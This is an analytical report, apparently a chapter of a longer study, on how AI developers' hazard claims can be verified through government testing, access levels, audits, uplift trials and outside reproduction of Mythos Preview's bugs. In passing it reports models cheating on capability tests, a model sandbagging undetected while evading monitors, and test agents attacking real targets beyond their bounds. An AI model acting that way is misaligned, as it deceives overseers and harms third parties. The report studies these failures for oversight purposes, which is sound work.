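Nuclear weapons secrets belong mainly to the government. The correct answer to a question about building a bomb may be classified, so the developer can't mark its own model's answers. According to Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, had been testing Anthropic's models since February 2024. The NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level measurements and guidance, and Anthropic does not publish the results.

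This arrangement protects the secrets well because a developer can't leak information it has never seen. But if the NNSA's experts misjudged an answer, Anthropic would struggle to find out. Anthropic's claims about nuclear hazards would therefore partly repeat what the government had told it, and a verifier would do better to ask the NNSA directly.

For most other hazards, the main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving its predecessor access to major new models before and after release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two companies have since given CAISI and AISI several versions of their filters and details of known weaknesses. This helps the testers judge whether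 a released product is safe, as well as what the underlying model can do.

### The access a tester needs

Charnock and colleagues divide a tester's access into use of the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before:

| Level | Use of the model | Information about the developer's own tests | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
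| AL1 | Ask questions with the safeguards on or off, and read the model's written reasoning | Brief statements about the results | At least 20 |
| AL2 | See how probable the model considered each word, and train it further on the tester's data | A detailed account of the methods | At least 20 |
| AL3 | See and change the activity inside the model | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 |

A tester with AL1 access can read the model's written reasoning, which can help them tell whether it failed because it lacked the ability or because it refused. With AL2, the tester can use the probabilities to get a precise result in fewer attempts, and further training can bring out dangerous abilities that ordinary questions miss. At AL3, the tester can look for signs inside the model that it is holding back.

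Testers need enough time to repeat tests that go wrong. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours per run of Zero Energy, so twelve runs one after another would take about three weeks. Testers can do several runs at once, but they may not notice a problem such as AISI's router until they look through the results.

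The figure of 20 working days comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it precisely. (A later section covers what regulators can compel.) Charnock and colleagues think the code requires at least AL1, but acknowledge that others may read the code differently. They argue that companies could already provide AL2 safely. AL3 is more speculative, because as of January no outside tester had tried it on a model with secret weights.

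The AI Evaluator Forum has published a shorter list of minimum conditions, called AEF-1. According to Charnock and colleagues, the standard requires enough technical access to assess the property being tested. It also recommends that testers receive, where relevant, the developer's standing instructions to the model, the developer's own test results, information about training and a list of known vulnerabilities. This is more flexible than requiring a fixed level of access, but the developer and the tester may disagree about what is enough.

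More access gives a tester more to leak or misuse. A dishonest tester could use a version of the model without safeguards to carry out a real attack, and an honest tester who works for several companies might accidentally reveal their secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the model's weights on the developer's servers, issuing accounts that expire, and showing the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. Other industries already do this for their auditors.

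### When a test reaches real targets

A tester can also cause harm by accident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the live internet and run them with some safety filters off to learn what the models could really do.

The agents' instructions identified the three simulated networks they were supposed to attack and named several systems as out of bounds. OpenAI says AISI found 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. AISI has since investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack during the incident.

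The two conditions that made the test realistic also made it dangerous. AISI has since tightened its security, and it ran Zero Energy without internet access. That was sensible, but it made the test less realistic, because a real attacker can download tools and look things up. A regulator that requires realistic tests has to decide who will contain them, and a government laboratory is not automatically safer than a company's.

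### What an audit assumes about honesty

Even a careful tester with deep access usually has to trust the developer about something, such as whether it supplied the right version of the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this trust explicit. Unlike Charnock and colleagues' levels, which describe what a tester can see, AALs measure how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion.

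AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor mainly examines a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company, so a company determined to deceive the auditor could succeed. At AAL-2, the auditor needs more confidential information, relies less on the company's own statements, and examines the whole company, including how it uses models internally. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all advanced developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

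Auditors at AAL-3 assume even less, but only at AAL-4 can they rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level is feasible yet, technically or organisationally. A court should not, therefore, treat any current closed test as proof that the developer was honest. Such a test may still be good evidence if deceiving the testers would have been difficult or if the developer had little to gain from it.

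Closed testing is more convincing when it confirms a hazard than when it fails to find one, because a positive result depends less on the developer's honesty. If AISI watches a model take over a network, the developer can't easily have faked the ability, though it could have supplied a more capable model than the one it described. If AISI finds nothing, the developer may have supplied a weaker model or withheld information that the testers needed.

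### Tests that find too little or too much

Poor elicitation has a similar effect. AISI limited each run of The Last Ones to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. AISI has also found that raising the compute limit changes both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast the best models appear to improve. AISI presented its Zero Energy results as a minimum because better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance might have improved them.

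A verifier who wants reassurance needs to know the most a model can do, and no amount of testing can guarantee that it has found this limit. The best available approach is to give several teams generous budgets and ask each to publish what it tried and whether more effort was still improving the results. A model may also perform below its ability when it recognises a test, and OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when OpenAI staff pushed it to evade their monitors.

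Tests can also exaggerate a model's abilities. In July, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. OpenAI found a similar problem in a biology test that asked models to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target. The instructions didn't say that there was only one right answer, but some early versions of Astra worked this out from the name of a setting on the test computer, which contained "single_true".

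When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test in which models write exploits for known browser flaws, OpenAI suspected a different problem, that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI discovered both problems because it could see what the models had done as well as their scores. Closed testers need access to transcripts for the same reason, even though the transcripts may contain hazardous content.

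### Dependence on the developer's goodwill

Testers are reluctant to annoy a company that can refuse them access next time. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of tests that use confidential information. They want standard terms that would stop companies from seeking out a friendly auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. They also want researchers to find alternatives to companies paying their own auditors.

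A developer can also choose which governments to cooperate with. The Decoder reported in May that Anthropic was apparently blocking the EU's access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI had approached the EU about early access to a cyber version of GPT-5.5. Without access, European regulators might have to rely on British or American findings about a model that could affect their citizens.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so testers don't need the developer's cooperation to examine it. AISI and CAISI jointly tested one such model, Kimi K3, in July and found it less capable at cyberattacks than the leading closed American models. But a developer that considers its model too dangerous to release won't publish the weights, so testers can't use this approach for the claims that are hardest to check.

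Developers have reasons to cooperate voluntarily. Customers and insurers trust an outside finding more than the company's own word, and testers sometimes find problems that its staff missed. Voluntary cooperation may therefore be enough for routine tests, but a verifier can't count on it when the developer expects the findings to cost it money.

### Findings the public cannot check

The public can't repeat a closed test because it doesn't have the model and often doesn't have the questions. Readers have to decide whether to trust the tester, much as they would otherwise have to with the developer.

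Readers can judge a tester partly by whether it publishes facts that weaken its own headline. AISI disclosed the router mistake in Zero Energy, listed the missing defences and reported the incident in which its own test reached real targets. A tester that only wanted attention could have left these out. AISI also describes its set-ups in enough detail for other experts to criticise them. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full version of an audit to the company's board and sometimes to regulators.

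Several testers can raise a verifier's confidence more than one can, if their results are independent. In the first section's example, one test result raised a verifier's confidence from 30% to 63%. A second, independent result of the same strength would raise it to 87%. But if the second tester reused the first one's faulty network, its result would add almost nothing.

The outside tests of Mythos Preview and Astra were partly independent. AISI, Irregular and XBOW used different tests, and all found a large improvement over earlier models. But they relied on the developers for access, so if a developer had substituted a different model, they would probably all have missed it. OpenAI also had four private companies try to get round Astra's safeguards, and none found a way that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. These companies have long-standing relationships with OpenAI, which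 give them valuable experience but make them a weaker check than a tester with no interest in being hired again.

Testers could make their private evidence easier to check by publishing a hash of the transcript after every run, including the failed ones. A judge who later examined the transcripts in private could confirm that none was missing or altered.

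## Harmless substitutes and trials with people

In closed testing, a few outsiders still have to read hazardous content. A substitute task avoids this by testing the model on harmless work that needs the same skills as the dangerous project. For example, a model that can work out why an experiment on a harmless virus failed can probably do the same for a dangerous one. A regulator can read the model's answers, and a court can discuss them in public. But somebody has to show that success at the harmless task indicates success at the dangerous one.

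### How testers build a substitute

Testers start by dividing a dangerous project into stages. They then list the skills each stage needs and look for a safe task that uses them. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, did this for biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, about three kinds of knowledge:

- Precursors, which someone would have to learn before the dangerous part.
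- Neighbours, which are close to a sensitive topic but less hazardous.
- Components, such as the mechanism that triggers a cyberweapon.

The team discarded every question an expert considered sensitive. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked that publishing the set complied with American export controls.

The discarded material included 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept as a private exam. Two freely available models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the researchers trained them to forget the subject. This is decent evidence that safe questions can stand in for sensitive ones. But both sets are multiple-choice, so the result doesn't show that either predicts whether someone could make a weapon. Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine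 the facts into a working procedure. They find a low score more informative, since a model that doesn't know the facts probably can't help.

WMDP is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of hazard. In 2024 the better of the two models already scored 76.3% on the biology questions, where guessing gives 25%, so there is little room left to distinguish today's models. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) uses a slightly smaller edition to check whether a model has forgotten hazardous knowledge. The automated tests for known biological weapons that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 did not include WMDP.

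Harmless substitutes include the troubleshooting questions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The VCT has 279 questions, 172 of which require the model to interpret an image. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it excludes explicitly hazardous material and so measures "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". Testers can make troubleshooting questions from harmless material. According to *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a similar test called ProtocolQA uses published laboratory protocols with a step changed or removed, and the model must explain how to correct the procedure.

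In the harder format that SecureBio recommends, each question lists four to ten statements, and someone guessing would get a four-statement question right about one time in sixteen. Expert virologists average about 22%. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties, and newer models do better. Anthropic's September scores were 58% for Mythos 5.1, 59% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Opus 5. Gaps this small mean very little, since with an older version of the testing software Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5, 59% to 56%.

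A simulated computer network is a more realistic substitute because the model uses real attack techniques against a fake target. A success there is easier to interpret than a quiz score, although AISI's networks had no human defenders. The results are also more hazardous, because an attack that works on a simulated company may work on a real one that runs the same software.

### From the substitute to the danger

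A verifier who relies on a substitute is accepting an argument like this:

1. The model succeeds at the substitute.
2. The substitute needs the same skills as the dangerous project.
3. Those skills are what holds attackers back.
4. Therefore, the model raises the danger.

The first premise can be false even when the model scores well. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to design DNA that would get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic grading may pass designs that would not produce a working virus and reject some approaches that could. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

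A small change in the set-up can make the second premise fail. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. In one long virology task, everyone was given the published paper that describes the method. A real attacker would have had to find that paper, so the task no longer tested literature search, one of the skills it was supposed to test. The model made no clear difference, with participants scoring 53% with a model and 58% without.

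Growing human cells in a dish is an example of the third premise failing. In a laboratory trial described below, over half of the novices managed it with only the internet. The trial's designers had expected most of them to fail, because people usually learn the sterile technique from a mentor. A model that gives good advice on growing cells therefore removes a smaller obstacle than the designers thought. In cybersecurity, Li and colleagues point out that writing an exploit for a valuable target can take years, but that people with much less skill can use it once someone has packaged it into a toolkit. Other attackers lack materials rather than skill, because major suppliers won't sell them certain chemicals, however well a model explains the chemistry.

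The argument also depends on the assumption that a person can get the skill out of the model and use it. In a benchmark, the model answers clear questions written by experts. A novice has to know what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong and then do the work by hand. Testing the model alone can't measure whether novices can do this, so researchers have to run trials with people.

### A laboratory trial with novices

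The largest such trial took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 participants access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The models, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had their safety filters turned off.

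Every participant had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, which together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The researchers told participants what to achieve, but participants had to find their own protocols and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

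The virus was harmless. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the virus can't replicate naturally and that people generally consider it simpler to build than influenza. A panel of biosecurity and other experts weighed the ethical risks and approved publication.

The design would also make it hard for the researchers to bias the result. They registered their main measure before the trial began. An independent statistician assigned people to groups using public random numbers from NIST, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from. One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers. It had a seat on the advisory panel but no authority over the design.

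The models made no visible difference on the main measure, which was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, one more or one fewer would change the comparison considerably.

The models may have helped with individual steps. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The people with models also finished the task about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these, a larger share of people with models reached the step than of people without.

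Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model, a step they decided on after seeing the data. They estimated uplift as a ratio:

uplift = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

The estimate for a typical task of this kind was 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the statistical model's assumptions, there was about an 85% chance that AI helped at all.

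### What the trial rules out

The interval makes a fivefold uplift on tasks like these very unlikely for mid-2025 models. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that some forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. They therefore did not expect danger to rise in proportion to laboratory success.

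A twofold uplift remains possible. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of people would succeed without a model and 40.4% with one, a ratio of about 2.1. Outside forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, a ratio of about 2.3. Both ratios fall within the interval. The forecasts were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but we can't tell from the trial whether they were wrong about how much AI would help.

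The main result is weak reassurance when measured by the likelihood ratio from the first section. Hong and colleagues calculated that if models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it, and so a 64% chance of missing it. If models had no effect, the trial would have had at least a 95% chance of finding no significant effect, assuming the usual 5% threshold. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.64 ÷ 0.95, or 0.67. A verifier who considered a doubling as likely as no effect would lower the probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%. The same calculation for a tripling gives about 22%.

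The models used in the trial are also out of date. Participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days, so they did most of the work with older systems such as o3. On the harder format of the VCT, o3 scored 44% and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Nobody knows how much of that improvement would carry over to the laboratory. But one of the main problems in the trial was that models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make fewer of these errors. The trial is therefore weak evidence that a developer's latest model is safe.

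The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and may have been harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and attempted separate tasks, so they never had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry one project from start to finish. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks, more experience or a helper. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by one of the people who ran the trial, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

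### Why benchmarks point the other way

The contrast with tests on paper is striking. Zhang and colleagues ran their digital tasks with a similar generation of models and found a far larger effect:

| Task | With a model | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 27.7% | 5.1% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 10.4% | 4.0 |
| Growing cells (laboratory) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.2 |
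| All three core tasks (laboratory) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |

On the VCT, novices with models even beat the experts' average of 22%. Only ten people took the written tests in that study, though each answered many questions. Zhang and colleagues' headline figure, that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds, while the laboratory estimate of 1.42 is a ratio of success rates. Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, a factor of about 3.4.

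One explanation for the contrast is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping a dish sterile or recognising healthy cells by eye. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

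Another possibility is that novices can't tell good advice from bad. Benchmark questions use an expert's vocabulary, and an expert would notice a wrong answer. A year later, Anthropic's testers saw that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. In a laboratory, a novice who gets one step wrong may not find out for days.

Novices may also have used the models poorly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with models never uploaded an image, although many problems were visible in the dish. But participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

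Zhang and colleagues' participants were also novices, and models helped them a great deal, so inexperience alone doesn't cancel the benefit. That makes the physical work a plausible cause of the gap. But these participants were given their questions and didn't have to work out what to ask. They also didn't get everything the models could offer. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the best model alone scored 60.5%, while novices with models scored 42.2%.

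The results may also disagree less than the table suggests, because the laboratory trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit. All four explanations could be partly right, but they affect a hazard claim differently. If hands-on skill is the obstacle, a higher VCT score adds little danger until models get better at teaching practical technique. If the obstacle is that people use models poorly, a model's uplift could grow after release as users become more skilled. A verifier would then have to repeat the trial with trained users even though the model had not changed.

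### Newer trials in system cards

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found one such trial among seven developers, a planning exercise by Anthropic with groups of eight to ten people. It listed none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or the other three developers. Anthropic has since run several more, but participants in the Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 trials wrote plans rather than doing laboratory work.

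The trial described in the first section, in which biologists wrote a protocol for recovering a virus, shows how noisy results from such small groups are. People using Claude Opus 4.5 made an average of 5.6 critical errors, while those using its successor, Opus 4.6, made 6.6. The newer model is unlikely to be worse at this task. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its sixteen hours over four days rather than three, which may explain some of the difference, and chance could easily explain the rest. Five attempts by Mythos Preview working without a person averaged 4.0 errors, about the same as the 4.3 for people using it, so the people added little to the protocols the model could write alone.

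In a second trial, ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. The graders did not consider any plan both likely to succeed and much improved by the model. They noticed that the model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported a trial that used a different kind of substitute, a defensive task instead of an offensive one. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI models, had sixteen hours to design a way to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the model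 largely made up for the generalists' lack of expertise.

That conclusion is plausible, but the exercise can't establish it, because every team had the model and nobody knows how close the generalists would have come without it. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise didn't test this. The design is still promising, because the teams practised advanced biological planning and produced something a regulator could safely read. Its weakness is the second premise, since protecting a crop and attacking people may need different skills.

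Any trial also needs a baseline. Anthropic measured Mythos Preview's uplift on novel weapons against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker. Hong and colleagues compared models with the 2025 internet, and the comparison of Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 used the model's predecessor as the baseline. A new model could offer large uplift over the 2023 tools and almost none over a rival that anyone can already download. Comparing it with the 2023 tools better shows how far the danger has grown since then, while comparing it with current rivals better shows whether withholding it would help. A developer should say in advance which baseline its hazard claim uses.

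GovAI notes that careful trials take too long to fit between commercial releases, and recommends running them on a separate schedule, ideally every six months. A regulator could then use benchmarks to make a quick estimate for each new model, and use the trials to check whether those estimates are still valid. GovAI considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle to the trials than a shortage of money.

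### Whether testers can publish a substitute

Published questions can end up in a model's training data, which lets the model score well from memory. People can also cheat by looking the questions up. A few of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the benchmarks early.

Publication also makes it easier to train a model to score badly. Li and colleagues used WMDP to demonstrate a method for making models forget hazardous topics, which cut the better model's biology score from 76.3% to 30.9%, not far above guessing. This can improve safety if the developer keeps control of the weights, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't stop someone with the weights from teaching the knowledge back to the model. A low score is therefore less reassuring if the developer has trained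 the model to forget the subject, so a verifier should ask about this.

The other worry is that a set of questions could serve as a guide. WMDP's filters removed questions that experts thought sensitive, but questions that are safe individually can be more useful together, especially if their headings show which stages experts consider important. Li and colleagues kept to topics that they thought would add little risk, and an unskilled person could easily find much of the material online. This makes the test safer to publish, but also a weaker measure of what an expert attacker could gain from a model.

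A sensible compromise is to publish the method and some of the questions, and keep a matching set private, as Li and colleagues did with their 122 questions. If the two sets are equally hard and a model scores 80% on the public set but 60% on the private one, it has probably memorised some answers. Hashed answer keys can help when each question has one exact answer. Anthropic also uses an RNA design test from the company Dyno Therapeutics. The test's sequences are unpublished, so a model can't have seen them in training.

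Trials with people are much easier to publish. Hong and colleagues described their tasks, the standards for success and the results in detail, because the virus was harmless. A future model may well have been trained on their paper, but it would still have to help a new group of novices grow living cells.

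## Independent reproduction and later disclosure

Some hazard claims are eventually tested, for example when a rival reproduces the withheld result, as happened with Google's quantum circuits, or when the developer publishes it. In each of the four cases below, someone made a claim and withheld the evidence, and the claim was later tested in some way. Because these cases were selected, they can't be used to estimate the rate of false alarms. People tend to retest warnings that are famous, easy to check and already in doubt, and the results for warnings that were never retested are unknown.

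### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI warned that people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released a version with 124 million parameters but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model and the training data and code. Newspapers summarized this as "too dangerous to release", although OpenAI had called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

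OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. By that time two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already trained and published a model of the same size, using computing worth about $50,000. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also trained a copy but decided not to release it.

Later research supported OpenAI's claim about what GPT-2 could do. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility. They rated text from the next-largest version, which was already public, 6.72, so the withheld version added very little. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but when OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

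That is only weak evidence against the claim about consequences. Nine months is a short time, and people may have misused the smaller versions without anyone noticing. The result would also have looked much the same if the delay had worked as OpenAI intended.

### The botulinum toxin that had an antidote

In October 2013 Barash and Arnon, of California's public health department, reported in *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* that bacteria from a baby with botulism made an unknown type of toxin. Scientists had recognised seven types, A to G, and had not added one for about forty years. In tests on mice, neither the standard antitoxins nor a US Army product that covered all seven types neutralised the new toxin. The journal published the finding without the gene sequence, because someone might have used it to make a poison with no treatment.

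Scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later obtained the strain. In 2015 Maslanka and colleagues at the CDC reported that the toxin was a hybrid, with parts resembling types A and F, and that type A antitoxin completely neutralised it. Doctors already used products containing that antitoxin to treat botulism.

The toxin was real, but the claim that no treatment existed, which was the reason for the secrecy, was wrong. The mistake is no reason to suspect the Californian team of exaggerating, since one laboratory's tests can mislead anybody. The secrecy probably made the mistake harder to catch, because anyone who compared the sequence with those of known toxins would have seen its resemblance to type A and had a reason to try the type A antitoxin again. But correcting the mistake required only a second laboratory with a sample, not publication. A regulator faced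 with a similar claim could arrange such a test at once.

### Recognising Mythos Preview's bugs

Outsiders have retested Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview far more often than either of these. Anthropic had withheld the model and nearly all of the flaws behind the claim, but maintainers had fixed the few flaws that Anthropic described, so anyone could download the old code and try other models on it.

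Most testers used two of these flaws. The first is in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, which copied data into a space too small to hold it, one of the most familiar mistakes in programming. The second is the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which depends on how a counter behaves when it wraps round. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review of the dispute by a former penetration tester, notes that Anthropic called the first "relatively straightforward" and the second "quite subtle".

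The replication that Schneier and Lie cited came from Aisle, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. The same review adds that Schneier is apparently an adviser to the company. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Aisle's chief scientist, Fort, described extracting the two flawed functions and showing them to eight small or cheap models. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. Only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, even though the prompt told the models which kind of arithmetic to consider.

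A reader then noticed that one of the models also reported the FreeBSD flaw in the repaired code. Fort responded by running six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the flawed function in all 18 runs and the repaired one in 12 of 18. As a group, the models were therefore only 1.5 times as likely to flag the flawed function as the repaired one, though one model got all six of its answers right.

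The models would probably raise fewer false alarms about ordinary code than about repaired code, which still looks suspicious. But the FreeBSD kernel has roughly 35,000 source files, so even if the models raised a false alarm in just 1% of them, someone would have to check 350 reports.

Recognising a flaw is useful to an attacker who already knows where to look. When maintainers publish a fix, anyone can see which lines changed, and a cheap model can then explain the flaw to someone who wants to attack unpatched machines. Mythos Preview adds little for that purpose. The test provides much less evidence about attackers searching for unreported flaws, the danger Anthropic had described.

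### Finding the bugs unaided

Semgrep, which also sells security software, set a harder task in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five public models the whole file that contained each flaw and asked them only to find a vulnerability. None of the 80 attempts, 40 at each flaw, was fully correct, and only three named the right function as the main finding.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports much better results with a different setup. The model divided the file into parts, then a separate AI agent examined each part and could consult the rest of the code.

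| What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The flawed function, with hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| The whole file | No full answer in 40 attempts | No full answer in 40 attempts |
| The whole file, divided up by the model | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 3 of 3 each | Opus 4.6, 3 of 3; GPT-5.4, 0 of 3 |

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's runs but found it in all three of Vidoc's. Measuring Mythos Preview's uplift against Semgrep's result would have greatly overstated it. Vidoc's set-up also had limits. Both models it ran found a flaw in the encryption library Botan every time but got only part of the way to known flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL.

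It is debatable whether naming the file containing a bug counts as help. *Will It Mythos?*, a benchmark built from the bugs that Anthropic publicised, does not treat it as a hint, because auditors normally examine files one by one. Anthropic's procedure also went through files, starting with the most promising. This is a fair defence of the detection results, but it does not account for false alarms from all the other files.

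The independent researcher clearbluejar measured those false alarms in *System Over Model, Tested*, running Aisle's scanning program on about 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw with two open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. Both models missed the flaw at first. One had cited a safety check that wasn't in the code, but it found the flaw in all 17 reruns on the same file. False alarms were harder to eliminate. That model's first run reported 30 findings, only one of which was a real defect, and that defect wasn't the FreeBSD flaw. An extra stage that checked whether an attacker could reach each reported flaw cut the 30 findings to five.

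Aisle built that program to search far more code. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes using OpenAI's smallest model at the time to scan the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 7.5 million lines. The scan produced hundreds of candidates, and Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 that ranked highest. Some were real bugs that nobody had reported. A maintainer soon confirmed at least one of them, and another may be a security flaw about 26 years old. The weekend's scans and tests cost under $100 in total.

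This is good evidence that a cheap model can find new bugs without being shown where they are, but weaker evidence that it would have found Mythos Preview's bugs. For the published FreeBSD flaw, Fort gave the model only the file that contains it. In a wider search, the flaw might not have ranked high enough among the hundreds of candidates for anyone to read about it.

Niels Provos, who had added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998, tested for the flaw himself. In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, he explains that his system identified the flaw just by reading the code, using a public model. He then steered Opus 4.6 by hand until it could crash a live copy of OpenBSD. He already knew about this flaw, so a later run is more informative. In that run, GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, found an unreported 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library without Provos steering the search.

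*You Don't Need Mythos*, by the security company Theori, says that Theori's scanner found every flaw highlighted in Anthropic's announcement, plus twelve new ones, without anyone choosing in advance which functions to scan. If this is right, it is the strongest of the reproductions. But Theori sells the scanner, so its claim needs outside checking as much as Anthropic's does.

It is also unclear whether the FreeBSD flaw tests discovery at all. Ottenheimer (2026) notes in *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing* that MIT fixed the same shared code in 2007 but FreeBSD never applied the fix. He argues that Mythos Preview may have recalled the old fix from its training data. The cheaper models could have done the same, so this flaw is a poor test of discovery for either side.

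In April 2026, an expert with a good set-up could probably find serious unknown flaws without Mythos Preview, which would make the uplift for experts smaller than the announcement suggested. The uplift may have been larger for novices, because Anthropic had done little more than ask the model to find a vulnerability, whereas most of the successful reproductions relied on systems that security specialists had designed. The model's advantage for novices shrinks as specialists publish those systems.

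### Exploits and Anthropic's reply

The reproductions are much less informative about exploits. Fort asked models how an attack might work but didn't have them build one, and Vidoc Security didn't attempt Anthropic's full FreeBSD exploit.

However, another group had built an exploit for the FreeBSD flaw before the announcement. According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, FreeBSD published its fix on 26 March 2026. Three days later, the security group Calif asked Claude to write an exploit, and Opus 4.6 produced two working ones in about four hours. So once the flaw was public, an attacker didn't need Mythos Preview to exploit it.

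Anthropic's closest reply is about exploits in general. It reported that Mythos Preview consistently beat every other model tested on three exploit-writing benchmarks, one of which Anthropic had helped to develop. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that on another, ExploitBench, the model achieved the most serious kind of attack on 16 to 18 of 41 known browser flaws, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5. Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure, also saw a clear improvement in the model's ability to combine several flaws into one working demonstration. The claim of uplift is therefore better supported for exploits than for finding flaws, but these results don't address the criticism that cheaper models can find the same bugs.

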